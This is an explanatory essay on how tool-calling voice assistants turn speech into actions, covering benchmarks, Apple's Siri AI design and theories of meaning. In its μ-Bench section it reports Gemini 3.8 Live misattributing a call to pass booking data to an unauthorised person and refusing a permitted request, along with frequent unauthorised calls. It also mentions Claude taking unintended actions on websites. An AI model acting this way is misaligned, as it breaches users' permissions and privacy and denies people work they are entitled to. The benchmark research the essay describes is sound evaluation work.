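*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential version of this loop. Earlier work had mostly used language models either to reason in text or to choose actions. ReAct alternated the two, so the model writes a "thought", then an action, then receives an observation, and repeats the cycle.

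In their notation, the context at step t contains all earlier observations and actions, plus the latest observation:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

A policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action in that context. If A is the set of actions that affect the outside world and L is the set of everything the model could write, ReAct enlarges the action space to

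$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

An element of L is a thought. It becomes part of the context and so affects later choices, but it changes nothing outside the model and produces no observation. In the calendar example, "Focus time has no guests, so this isn't the meeting" would be a thought.

The first tools were simple. The model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. It learned the format from three to six examples in its instructions, without further training. On a test of checking factual claims, ReAct got 60.9% right, compared with 58.9% for acting alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone. On questions that required combining several pages, it got 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. In a sample of wrong answers to these questions, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. However,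 ReAct sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

ReAct did best in a text game about household tasks and in a simulated online shop, where, with one or two examples, it beat systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 and 10 percentage points. But it is disputed whether the thoughts caused this success. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in such tasks to how closely the examples resembled the task. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, affected its performance.

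This criticism applies less directly to current assistants, although the basic loop has stayed the same. Many models now learn to write tool calls during training, and the harness usually supplies tool descriptions and schemas instead of worked examples of the same task.

### What the developer still controls

The developer of a model-driven assistant still chooses the tools, who may use them, which actions need confirmation, and what counts as a well-formed call. The developer can put these rules in the code, which enforces them whatever the model writes, or in the model's instructions, which work only if the model follows them.

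*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods. Its benchmark, VAmoS Energy, simulates the billing line of an electricity company. The assistant has sixteen tools for tasks such as taking payments and arranging instalments. Code inside the tools blocks access to an account until the caller has given the account number, a full name and one further detail, such as a postcode. Other rules, such as quoting the terms of a payment plan before creating it, appear only in the instructions. Code can't fully enforce every rule. For example, the tools can't stop the model from making up account details, even when they withhold the real ones.

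The assistants respected the access rule on 99.0% of calls but made the right changes to the account on only 54.8%. An assistant that does nothing also respects the rule, so they may have identified callers correctly on fewer than 99.0% of calls. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in assistants that several people share. One model, Freeze-Omni, completed none of its sessions but scored 76% on a measure that covers respect for permissions and privacy. Such models tended to forget what earlier speakers had said, so they had little to leak.

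Even a rule in code can fail if the model supplies the information that the code checks. In μ-Bench, participants had different permissions, and the software checked every call against the permissions of whoever the model named as the requester. In one restaurant scenario, Cameron, who had no access to the booking, asked for the party size. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live made the call in the name of Avery, who did have access, and gave Cameron the answer. The model also refused to split the bill by item for Blake, who had permission for that, because an earlier attempt to read the booking on Blake's behalf had failed.

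Among the four systems that Lin and colleagues tested with tools, between 22% and 72% of sessions contained at least one unauthorised or misattributed call. VAmoS Energy prevents this particular problem because, once a caller has passed the identity check, its tools use the verified account and don't accept an account number from the model.

### Narrow tools and general tools

Each of VAmoS Energy's sixteen tools does one thing that a developer had in mind. A model can call them in 65,536 (16⁴) different sequences of four, even before counting different inputs, so no one can review them all. But every sequence uses only these sixteen tools, and a developer can list what each one can do to an account.

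General tools don't allow such a list. A code runner may have only one input, the program to run. The harness can check that the input is text, but that check gives almost no information about what the program will do. A browser tool may offer only "open", "click" and "type", yet a click can buy a ticket, delete a photo or submit a form, depending on the page. An assistant that has no function for cancelling train tickets can still use a browser to cancel one on the railway's website. Developers still wrote all the code that runs, but those who wrote the cancellation page intended it for passengers, and the assistant's developers may never have thought about trains.

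Requests to general tools can also be much longer than "Text Anna". *Talk2Agent* (2026) tests how well a voice interface passes spoken instructions to a text-based agent that operates a computer. One of its collections contains 600 recordings of people describing 60 tasks, and the median recording lasts almost two minutes.

Developers can limit a general tool by blocking certain websites, cutting off internet access or requiring confirmation before a purchase. To do this, they have to anticipate what could go wrong, whereas with narrow tools they only have to decide what to permit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

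### When a choice takes effect

Xu and colleagues call the point where a guess starts to have consequences the "commitment boundary". In a conventional assistant, it is fairly easy to find because it usually comes just before the handler runs. In the tool-calling loop, every call may be such a boundary, and some matter far more than others. For example, reading the calendar twice does no harm, but the user can't take back a text that Priya has read.

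Xu and colleagues distinguish when the speaker finishes from when the system commits to an interpretation. An assistant can start working before the speaker finishes, if it can still discard the work. One system in their survey predicted the end of a turn up to 2.56 seconds ahead, which made its replies about half a second faster on average but increased its computation by 28%. An assistant can also wait after the speaker finishes, for example to ask which Priya the speaker meant. For the late message, it could safely look up the next meeting while the user was still talking and wait only to send the text.

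Writing tool calls early can reduce accuracy. The survey compares DuplexSLA, a model that writes tool calls during the conversation, with a system that works in separate stages. DuplexSLA averaged 85.6% accuracy on 900 test cases with a delay of 0.65 seconds, while the staged system averaged 91.3% with a delay of 2.77 seconds. The test only compared the calls with the expected ones, so it doesn't show whether they would have worked in a real service.

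Xu and colleagues call the complete path from an authorised action to a confirmed result "agency closure". The system runs the action, observes what changed, compares this with what the user wanted, deals with any mismatch, and tells the user the outcome. "Agency" here means only the causal path from speech to consequences, and doesn't imply beliefs or intentions. If Priya's number is out of date and the text fails, closure requires the assistant to notice and then try her email address or tell the user. Saying "I've texted Priya" without checking the result isn't closure. In the restaurant example, the assistant passes OpenAI's test only if exactly one reservation exists, it has the right date, and the assistant confirms it after the tool has succeeded.

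To compare designs, Xu and colleagues ask which part of a system owns the state, the decisions, the execution and the verification. For the late message, the answers might be:

| | Conventional assistant | Model-driven assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State: what the system knows so far | A record with slots that a developer defined | The accumulated text of requests, calls and results |
| Decisions: what to do next | Developer code | The language model, subject to the harness's checks |
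| Execution: carrying it out | The handler | The harness and the functions behind the tools |
| Verification: whether it worked | Developer code | Often the language model, which reads the tool's result |

The model makes decisions that the developer's code used to make, but execution hardly changes. The model often does the verification too, although a developer can add a separate check. Xu and colleagues warn that when a component reports on the success of its own decision, the report isn't independent evidence of what happened.

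### How often spoken requests become correct actions

Many tests of spoken tool use measure only whether the system picks the right tool and inputs, which can overstate how well it performs the task. Xu and colleagues describe a test with 100 recordings of natural, hesitant speech, in which a model scored 0.876 out of 1 on choosing tools but completed only 60% of the tasks on the first attempt. The survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) adds that a system can choose the right tool when it should have done nothing. If someone says to a friend, "I should text Anna that I'm late", the messaging tool fits the words, but nobody has asked the assistant to send anything.

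More demanding tests have the assistant talk to a simulated caller and then check what it did. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) used 278 customer-service tasks from retail, airlines and telecoms. A run succeeded if the company's database ended up in the right state and the assistant had told the caller what they needed to know. GPT-5, using text, completed 85% of the tasks. Voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31–51% when the caller had an American accent and a quiet line, and 26–38% with varied accents, noise and interruptions. The researchers reviewed 91 failed runs and attributed 79–90% of the failures to the assistant, so an unreliable simulated caller doesn't explain most of them.

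These March 2026 scores were out of date within weeks. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, an update from the company behind the benchmark, reports that the best voice score rose from 30% for a model from August 2025 to 67% for one from April 2026. The last 29 percentage points came from an xAI model that reasons before it acts. This supports the idea behind ReAct, although reasoning learned in training differs from the prompted thoughts that the 2024 critique examined. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) reports 82.0%, but on a version of the test in which the caller and the assistant never talk over each other, so the two figures aren't comparable.

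Performance depends heavily on how difficult the calls are. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which simulated credit-card support calls on a quiet line, voice assistants completed 63.1% of 3,300 calls. In VAmoS Energy, its harder successor, callers make two to four requests each, are sometimes angry, and may have a television on. Meyer and colleagues ran fourteen systems three times on each of 100 tasks and excluded 402 of the 4,200 calls for faults in the benchmark. The systems completed 29.1% of the remaining calls, ranging from 17.3% for the worst to 44.7% for the best, Grok Voice. The team chose difficult tasks, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary call fails.

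Some decline is to be expected as the number of requests grows. During development, a reference assistant completed 94 of 112 calls with a single request, or 84%. If each additional request had the same independent chance of success, it would complete a call with n requests with probability

$$P(n) = 0.84^n$$

If errors on each request were independent, about 70% of calls with two requests would succeed, 59% with three and 50% with four. The actual rates were 74%, 63% and 25%, so calls with four requests went much worse than predicted. But the calls in each group contained different tasks, so the number of requests may not be the only reason.

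Background television caused even more trouble than additional requests. The systems completed 38.7% of calls without background noise but only 8.6% with a news programme playing. Some treated the broadcast as the caller's speech and answered it. The software around the language model also made a large difference. Six systems used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, but their completion rates ranged from 17.3% to 36.4%.

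Every system failed the same three tasks, which required telling callers about an overdue instalment. The account tool covered only ordinary bills, so it showed that the caller owed nothing. The assistants repeated this without checking a second tool, which had the information about instalments. Meyer and colleagues count the misleading field as their own mistake and can't rule out that the tasks are unsolvable. Still, the case shows how developers can influence a model's choices without prescribing them, because a tool's result can make a further step look unnecessary.

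The simulated caller, itself an AI voice model, often couldn't tell when a call had failed. It declared its goal met on 2,072 calls, of which 54.2% had failed. It might hear "your payment is recorded" but couldn't check whether the assistant had recorded the right amount. A real customer would have the same problem, at least until the next bill arrived.

Lin and colleagues published the most recent of these results, in late November 2026. Each of their sessions involves between two and seven simulated people with different goals and permissions. A session succeeds only if

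$$S \land \left(\bigwedge_{u} V_u\right) \land P$$

where S means that the required tool actions happened and left the right final state, V_u means that participant u got the right treatment, which may be a refusal, and P means that the assistant revealed nothing private to the wrong person. A single failure makes the whole session fail. The researchers also calculated a stricter score that requires the assistant to make no unauthorised calls along the way:

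| System | Sessions completed | Completed without unauthorised calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 65.4% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 65.0% | 46.8% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 57.6% | 46.6% |
| Seeduplex 3.0 | 50.0% | 26.0% |

Even the best system reached the right result by permitted means in only about half of the sessions. When the number of participants rose from two or three to between four and seven, the four systems' success rates fell by a relative 20–29%, averaged over sessions with and without tools.

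Lin and colleagues also tested whether better interpretation would solve the problem. They gave MiniCPM-o 4.5, the strongest freely downloadable model in the study, sessions that required conversation but no tools, and it completed 19.4% of them on its own. They then removed overlapping speech and told the model who was speaking, to whom, and what each person wanted. Even with most of the interpretation done for it, the model completed only 31.4%. Its remaining errors were mainly in keeping track of several people's goals and reconciling them. MiniCPM-o is much weaker than the leading systems, which may fail for different reasons.

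## How much do developers still decide in the assistants of 2026?

A phone assistant has at least two kinds of developer: the company that makes the assistant and the many companies that make the apps it controls. Siri is a good case for studying what each decides, because in 2026 Apple twice changed how it divides the work among its own engineers, app developers and a language model.

### SiriKit and its fixed domains

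Apple first opened Siri to other companies' apps in 2016, but only to certain types, including messaging, payments, internet calls and ride-hailing. MacRumors' *Apple Opens Siri to Third-Party Developers With iOS 10* (2016) gives the example "WeChat Kevin and tell him I'll be late." The programming interface, SiriKit, divided requests into domains. Apple's archived page *Siri for Developers* also lists car locks, workouts and shopping lists, each with a sample sentence.

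SiriKit fits the definition of a conventional assistant. Apple wrote the list of intents and their slots, and an app's developer wrote the handlers for the intents that suited the app. The developer couldn't add an intent to the list, and the custom intents Apple introduced in 2018 didn't remove this limit. Dodson (2018), in *Custom Intents with SiriKit iOS 12*, wanted to update a website by saying "add 0.8 hours of gaming time to Skyrim on the Switch". The command would have needed three slots, for the number, the game and the console, but Siri did not yet let apps define spoken commands of that kind.

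### The June design: a language model and Apple's schemas

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt Siri, on June 8. Its models run partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers, and Apple built them with Google and its Gemini models, according to MacTech's *Apple accelerates app development with new intelligence frameworks and advanced tools* (2026). In a recorded Q&A that week, Apple engineers said that a large language model now processes everything the user says and picks the action (Apple, 2026). A "system orchestrator" can run actions from many apps.

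Those actions are App Intents, which an app exposes to the rest of the system. Apps also describe their contents, such as contacts and messages, as "app entities". Developers could already define both as they liked, and the actions then appeared in places such as Shortcuts, an app in which users combine actions into routines. But Siri AI could run only App Intents that followed an app schema, Apple's fixed definition of a common action and its inputs. Apple groups the schemas into domains such as messages, mail, photos and calendar.

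Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026), a training video for developers, shows how this works in a sample app called UnicornChat:

1. The developer selects Apple's schema for sending a message, which fixes the inputs, including the recipient and the content.
2. The developer writes a function that takes these inputs, passes them to the app's existing messaging code and returns the sent message.
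3. A user asks Siri to send a message to Glow, one of the app's unicorns, asking for film recommendations.
4. Siri AI matches "Glow" to a contact in the app, fills in the inputs and runs the function without opening the app.

The developer's function does the same job as a SiriKit handler. Apple's engineers also decided part of the order of events before any model received a request. The presenter can't build the app in Xcode, Apple's programming tool, until the app has a second action for drafting a message, because Siri AI may need to show the user a draft before sending it.

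The model has more to do when a request involves several apps. In Apple's *Code-along*, another training video, a user asks who is coming to a picnic, moves it "to noon… actually 11:30 am", and then tells Siri to text the guests about the change, with emojis. Siri AI has to find the event, get the guests from it, pass them to a messaging app and write the text. This is much like telling "whoever I'm meeting next" about a delay. The calendar app describes its guests in a standard format for people, so its developer doesn't need to know which app will use the description or why. The demonstration was staged, so it shows what Apple designed Siri AI to do but not how often it succeeds.

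Even with a schema, app developers still have to decide what some requests mean for their data. If a user changes the time of a weekly event without mentioning repetition, the "repeat" input is empty, as it is when the user says "do not repeat this event". Code that treated both cases alike would either cancel the repetition by accident in the first case or fail to cancel it in the second. Apple marks each input as set or unset, so that an input set to no value means "remove this" and an unset input means "leave this alone". The model has to determine which one the user means, and the developer has to write code that handles each correctly.

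Other choices depend on what the user did earlier. If someone always messages a colleague through a particular app, that app can report this to the system, and Siri AI can use that information when the person says only "message Dan". An engineer at Apple calls these reports "interaction donations". So neither the app's developer nor the wording of the request "Text Anna" has to determine which app sends the text.

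### Why Apple chose fixed schemas

Many developers disliked the June design because their apps didn't fit Apple's domains. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, zulfishah (2026) asked on Apple's developer forum what would happen to actions such as "create tag". Another developer in the thread pointed to the hiking app in Apple's own sample code. No domain covered trails, so the app's users couldn't ask Siri AI to compare two routes.

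A developer in the same thread proposed an untested way around the limit. An app could contain its own AI agent and present it to Siri AI as someone to message. Siri AI would send the agent a request through the messaging schema, and the agent would carry it out. This might well work, because a schema fixes the type of input an action takes but not its purpose, so a field that accepts any text can also hold an instruction to another program.

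In the question session, a developer asked why Apple had hard-coded its schemas instead of using written skills that refer to an app's contents, an approach the developer associated with GPT and Claude. Apple's engineers said that schemas keep apps consistent, so someone who has learned to send messages by voice in one app can do it the same way in another. They also mentioned privacy, and safeguards that let Siri ask before it sends money or deletes a shared event. Finally, they said that Apple trains the model on each schema and supplies the phrases, so it can add languages without work from every app developer.

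Most of these reasons depend on Apple knowing in advance what an action does. If the schema defines an action as deleting a calendar event, Siri AI doesn't have to work out from the app's own description that running it could be a problem. The privacy argument is weaker, because the engineers said that Apple wants its AI to be personal and private but didn't explain why a fixed schema protects data better than a custom action under the same restrictions. The money example was also a little awkward, since another developer in the session had noted that Apple offered no schemas for finance.

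### Who decides when to ask

Siri AI can ask for confirmation before it runs an action because, Apple says, unintended side effects are a known risk with large language models. The system decides case by case whether to ask. It may change a personal event without asking but ask before moving a lunch with other guests. It treats content as private by default, so the app's developer has to specify which items the user has shared.

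Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* (2026), a reply on the developer forum, attributes these checks to "dynamic risk evaluation" but doesn't specify whether a model or a set of rules does the evaluating. Developers can add their own checks, such as requiring the user to unlock the phone first. They can also write code that reverses an action, according to Apple's *App Intents updates* (2026).

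Three parties share the decision. Apple designs the risk check, the app's developer supplies some of the facts it needs and may add stricter rules, and the user says yes or no. The language model can propose an action, but if the action triggers the check, the proposal alone isn't enough to run it.

### The November preview: custom actions and skills

On November 3, Apple dropped the requirement that actions fit a schema, at least for testing. According to the announcement reproduced in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026), Siri AI can carry out "any custom action you've built" under the new developer preview, including checking a delivery or booking a reservation. The hiking app could now offer an action that compares two trails.

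Anders Borum, a developer whom Tsai quotes, describes the change as mapping tool calling to App Intents, which means each custom App Intent becomes a tool in the loop described earlier. Borum adds that one App Intent often works well both for Siri AI and in Shortcuts. The app's code can be identical in both, but in Shortcuts a person arranges the actions beforehand, while in Siri AI the model can choose them after the user makes a request.

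The preview also lets apps supply skills, written instructions for requests that need several actions. According to Apple documentation quoted in Viticci's *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (2026), a skill can specify which App Intent Siri should use for each step, the order of the steps, how to resolve ambiguities, and "what not to do". This is close to what the developer in the June session had asked for.

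Viticci also examined the test version of the software and found how the model gets these instructions. The model first receives only the names and descriptions of the available skills. If one seems relevant, it calls a tool that loads the full text for use during that turn. Apple's example is a request to send "my favorite sneakers" to the user's partner. Siri AI has to find the shoes in a shopping app, work out who the partner is, look that person up in the contacts and pass the information to a messaging app.

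In the preview, an app still has to expose an action before Siri AI can perform it. No skill can make Siri AI cancel a train ticket through an app that has no App Intent for cancellation. Siri AI can read a "Cancel" button on the screen, but that doesn't let it press the button. In an example from Apple, Siri can't act on the songs visible in a music app unless the developer has linked them to app entities. The action space is much larger than it was in June, but it still consists of functions that developers chose to offer.

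Most iPhone owners don't yet have the custom actions and skills, which are only in test versions of iOS 27.3. The version of Siri AI that reached users in September, as part of iOS 27 and still labelled a beta, works with the schemas. Levytam (2026) reports in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* that developers can now try the custom actions and skills internally, and that Apple will accept apps that use them in its App Store from spring. In June, Apple said it would not initially release Siri AI on iPhones in the European Union, or release it at all in China until it had dealt with regulatory requirements.

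Access to apps already seems to matter a lot in the version that shipped. In a September review, *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) judged Siri AI's models to be well behind the best ones. Its advantages were that it was built into the device, knew the user's personal context and could act inside the apps people already used. A stronger model without that access might write a better apology to Priya but couldn't send it.

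### Is a skill a program or advice?

A skill looks like a program in some ways. A developer writes it in advance, it can list steps in order, and it names the functions to call. If Siri AI follows it exactly, the developer has decided the sequence, just as with a fixed function. Here is an invented skill for the late message:

```
name: running-late
description: Tell people in the user's next meeting about a delay

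1. Find the next event that has other guests.
2. If it has more than five guests, write only to the organiser.
3. Otherwise, write to all of them.
4. Never send a text to a landline.
```

This settles the case of the eleven guests, which earlier depended on the model, but only if the model loads the skill and follows it. Someone who says "I'm stuck in traffic, let them know" might not trigger the skill if the model doesn't connect the remark with the skill's description. A shortcut with the same steps would run them in the same order every time someone started it.

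A program can leave some choices open, as a skill does. Database programmers write queries that state which records they want and leave the order of the search to the database software. These queries are still programs because the software guarantees that the result will match the query, whatever order it searches in. A skill has no such guarantee. The model might write to all eleven guests because the user sounded worried, or because it overlooked the second step.

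Apple's own skills appear to be written for a reader that can use an explanation. Viticci found that Apple's instructions for managing files explain the new tools by comparing them with "bash commands", the typed commands that programmers have long used to control computers. The comparison is useful to a model that has learned those commands from its training text, but not to a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions.

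So a skill is advice, though a developer can make it very detailed and a model may follow it nearly every time. This matters most for prohibitions, since only a rule in code applies regardless of what the model writes. Putting "Never send a text to a landline" in the skill makes the mistake less likely, but the function that sends texts should also enforce the rule, because it can block the message.

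Apple's testing tools are divided the same way. Developers can test an App Intent without Siri by supplying inputs and checking the output, as they would for any other function. Developers who put a language model into their own apps can use a separate Apple tool for software whose output varies. It runs many sample requests and checks whether the model called the right tools, in the right order and with the right values.

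The November change gave the model many more actions to choose from, but it also let app developers give the model much more guidance about which to choose. An app with a detailed skill may leave the model less to work out than the same app with only a list of actions.

### Alexa+ and Gemini

Amazon and Google describe broadly similar assistants, with looser requirements for what an app must expose. When Amazon introduced Alexa+ in February 2025, it described large language models that direct groups of systems, functions and instructions called "experts", each responsible for a type of task such as controlling lights or booking restaurants. Other companies can connect their existing services. Alexa+ was also meant to use websites without the user's supervision. In Amazon's example, it finds someone to repair an oven through Thumbtack, arranges the visit and reports back.

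Google offers two ways for an assistant to use apps on Android phones. An app can expose functions for an assistant such as Gemini to call, similar to Apple's App Intents. In February 2026, Google also announced an early version of a feature that lets Gemini operate the ordinary screens of apps without suitable functions. The feature began with a few types of app, such as food delivery and ride-hailing. The user can watch and take over, and Google designed Gemini to alert the user before a sensitive step such as a purchase.

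The website and screen features are general tools, unlike anything in Apple's preview. Both descriptions are the companies' own accounts of what they built or planned, and don't show how reliably the products work. The oven example understates the importance of confirmation, because an unwanted repair visit can cost money.

The table compares the designs. Its entries for Alexa+ and Gemini follow the 2025 and 2026 announcements, which later versions may have overtaken.

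| Product | Who writes the actions | Who orders them | Who must confirm | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiriKit, from 2016 | App developers, for intents that Apple defined | Apple's and the app's code | The user, if that code asks | The app's handler |
| Siri AI, released in iOS 27 | Apple, and app developers who follow its schemas | The language model, within rules such as drafting before sending | The user, if the risk check or the app requires it | The app's code returns a result, which Siri AI reports |
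| Siri AI, iOS 27.3 preview | Apple and app developers, with or without a schema | The language model, with advice from skills | The user, under the same kinds of check | The app's code returns a result, which Siri AI reports |
| Alexa+ | Amazon, connected companies and the owners of websites | Language models, with instructions from Amazon | No one after the first request, in the oven example | Alexa+ reports that it has finished |
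| Gemini on Android | App developers, as functions or as ordinary screens | The language model | The user, before sensitive steps | Gemini, while the user can watch the screen |

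## Does the language part understand what is said?

Every assistant described so far carries out a request by running a function that someone wrote. According to the theory of meaning most favourable to a simple assistant, getting from the words to the right function is most of what understanding a command requires.

### Understanding as finding the right procedure

According to procedural semantics, to understand a sentence is to produce the right procedure for it, such as the steps for carrying out a command or finding the answer to a question. Johnson-Laird (1977), in *Procedural semantics*, drew an analogy with programming languages. A computer first compiles a program, translating it into instructions it can run, and then executes them. On this view, someone who understands "Text Anna" has compiled it but can still refuse to execute it.

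The best-known example is SHRDLU, a program that Winograd (1971) described in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*. SHRDLU answered typed questions and obeyed typed commands about coloured blocks on a table. The robot arm that moved the blocks was simulated, as *SHRDLU the Robot* explains, and so were the blocks. SHRDLU turned "Pick up a big red block" into a small program that searched for an object that was big, red and a block, cleared anything off the top of it, and grasped it. When the user typed "Grasp the pyramid" and there were several pyramids on the table, SHRDLU replied that it didn't know which one the user meant. It could also explain why it had moved a block, because it kept a record of the goal each step served.

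William Woods took the same approach to questions. His LUNAR system, from the early 1970s, let geologists ask about the Apollo moon rocks in English and turned each question into a database search.

By this standard, a conventional assistant understands the first half of "Text Anna that I'll be ten minutes late" quite well. "Text" selects a procedure and "Anna" selects an entry in the contacts. If there are two Annas, the assistant asks which one, as SHRDLU did with the pyramids. But it has no procedure for the second half and only copies the words into the message, so it would also send a nonsensical phrase like "I'll be ten bananas late". In "Set a timer for ten minutes", by contrast, code converts "ten minutes" into 600 seconds and counts them down. So a conventional assistant understands the command to send a text but not the message itself, even on the theory that favours it most.

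A language model can do more with the message, such as changing "she left her keys here" to "you left your keys here" or pointing out that the meeting ended an hour ago. Under procedural semantics, this would count as more understanding, because the model can produce suitable steps for more of what the speaker said.

The theory has to allow different procedures to have the same meaning. Two messaging apps may send a text in different ways, but "Text Anna" means the same thing in both. The philosopher Patrick Suppes discusses a similar case in *Procedural semantics*, an essay with the same title as Johnson-Laird's. Two different procedures may test whether a flower is a hybrid, and both test for the same property. Suppes concludes that properties are abstractions from procedures, but admits that nobody has a precise theory of how to abstract them.

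### Fodor's objection

In 1978 the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked procedural semantics in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother". Fodor argued that compiling a sentence only translates it from English into machine language, and that someone can translate one unknown language into another without knowing what either is about. In one of Fodor's examples, a program that simulates the Six-Day War and a program that simulates a game of chess could, by an unlikely accident, compile into identical machine instructions. The computer would then go through the same steps for both, and nothing in those steps would make them about a war rather than chess.

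Assistants provide a more realistic example. Developers often test an app on a simulated phone with made-up contacts. The handler for "Text Anna" can run there as it would on a real phone, but Anna doesn't exist and nobody receives a text. If the procedure were the whole meaning of the command, the command would mean the same thing on both phones.

Barwise wrote in *Some Computational Aspects of Situation Semantics* that "programs are the sorts of things to HAVE meanings, not to BE meanings." A program's meaning is the relation it sets up between things, such as two sets of numbers. Similarly, a sentence's meaning lies in relations between things in the world. For "Text Anna", these would include the relation between the speaker, a message and a particular person.

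Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, reports that Johnson-Laird, a defender of procedural semantics, accused Fodor of inventing strawmen. Dennett also complains that Fodor argued from general principles and took little interest in how the programs worked. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, treats procedural semantics more broadly, as the cognitive-science name for the view that an expression gets its meaning from its role in a system's thinking. On that view, the meaning of "Anna" depends on everything the system does with the name, so no single handler has to supply it.

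This theory is better, but it solves the problem of the simulated phone only if a name's role includes what happens outside the phone, such as Anna getting the message. Inside the software, the name "Anna" can play exactly the same role in a simulated phone as in a real one. Fodor later also made outside connections central. According to Dennett, by 1987 Fodor held that a causal link between a mental symbol and a property can make the symbol stand for that property, whatever role the symbol plays among other symbols.

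### The Chinese room

Searle's Chinese Room argument also started with programs that seemed to understand ordinary English. In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale built programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so.

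Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. Searle knows no Chinese. The rules say which symbols to pass out in response to which symbols coming in, and they identify the symbols only by shape. The rules are so good that people outside take the answers for those of a native speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the core of the reasoning, which comes to this:

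1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough.

Searle also applies the argument to SHRDLU and to any other program. He says a computer understands what a car or an adding machine understands, "namely, exactly nothing". If he is right, an assistant would not understand anything merely by running its program, whether it uses a list of intents or a language model.

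According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system, including the rule book and the notes, understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the entire system, he argues, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was not convinced by Searle's argument. *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) compares the memorised program to Dr. Jekyll and the person running it to Mr. Hyde. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more concrete version of this idea from the philosopher David Cole. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle or draw on his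 memories. So if anyone in the room understands the questions, it is apparently someone other than Searle.

Searle objects that the systems reply assumes what it should prove. A stomach also processes inputs according to some describable program, and nobody thinks it understands them. The systems reply is right that a whole can have abilities its parts lack, so Searle's original argument doesn't rule out understanding in the whole system. But that gives no reason to think that any particular program understands.

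The robot reply is more relevant to assistants. According to this reply, a computer shut in a room can't know what "hamburger" means, but one in a robot that can see, move and handle things could. Searle responds by moving the room into the robot's head. Some of the incoming symbols now come from a camera, and some of the outgoing ones move the arms, but the person inside still only matches shapes. For an assistant, the incoming symbols would come from a microphone and the outgoing ones might send texts, so the person inside could text Anna without knowing that she existed.

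Fodor, who had attacked procedural semantics two years earlier, argued in favor of computers on this point. He agreed with Searle that running a program is not enough by itself. But he argued that Searle had shown only that a person shuffling symbols in a robot's head is the wrong kind of causal link between symbols and the world, not that every other kind would fail. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, argued that a running program makes a machine do things, and that this gives it "a toehold in semantics". David Chalmers parodied Searle's reasoning by arguing that recipes are only symbols and symbols can't make anything crumbly, so following a recipe can't produce a crumbly cake.

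The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepts Searle's argument against the systems reply, and thinks that a system's symbols need a connection to the world through senses and movement. This is the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols can get their meaning from anything other than more symbols. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would face the same problem, because every definition would lead to more unknown words. Harnad has since argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding. No test of an assistant's behaviour could establish whether it has that feeling.

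### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) applied the grounding problem to language models with a thought experiment. Two people, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut B off and reply in B's place. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks A and A asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

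Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A model trained only on text is given only the language side of this relation. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) quotes their claim that such training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) takes the octopus in their thought experiment to stand for language models in general, including recent ones such as GPT-4.

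*The Dangers of Underclaiming* accepts that the conclusion follows if meaning is a relation between language and a reality outside it, but replies that some mainstream definitions of meaning don't require this. For example, if meaning is how expressions relate to one another, a model could learn a good deal of it from text alone.

Another reply, from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), is that the octopus fails because it lacks some crucial information, and that this doesn't show that language models in general can't understand. This seems right about the bear, because the octopus has read only two people's messages, while a language model has read much of what people have written about bears, sticks and emergencies. Current models give sensible advice about all three, so the thought experiment no longer predicts how language models behave. Bender and Koller could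 still say that sensible advice is possible without understanding.

That answer makes their scenario hard to use as a test. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reconstructs it as a version of the imitation game, in which a system passes if an average questioner thinks it understands. Used that way, it has the same severe drawbacks as Alan Turing's original test, since appearances may mislead the questioner.

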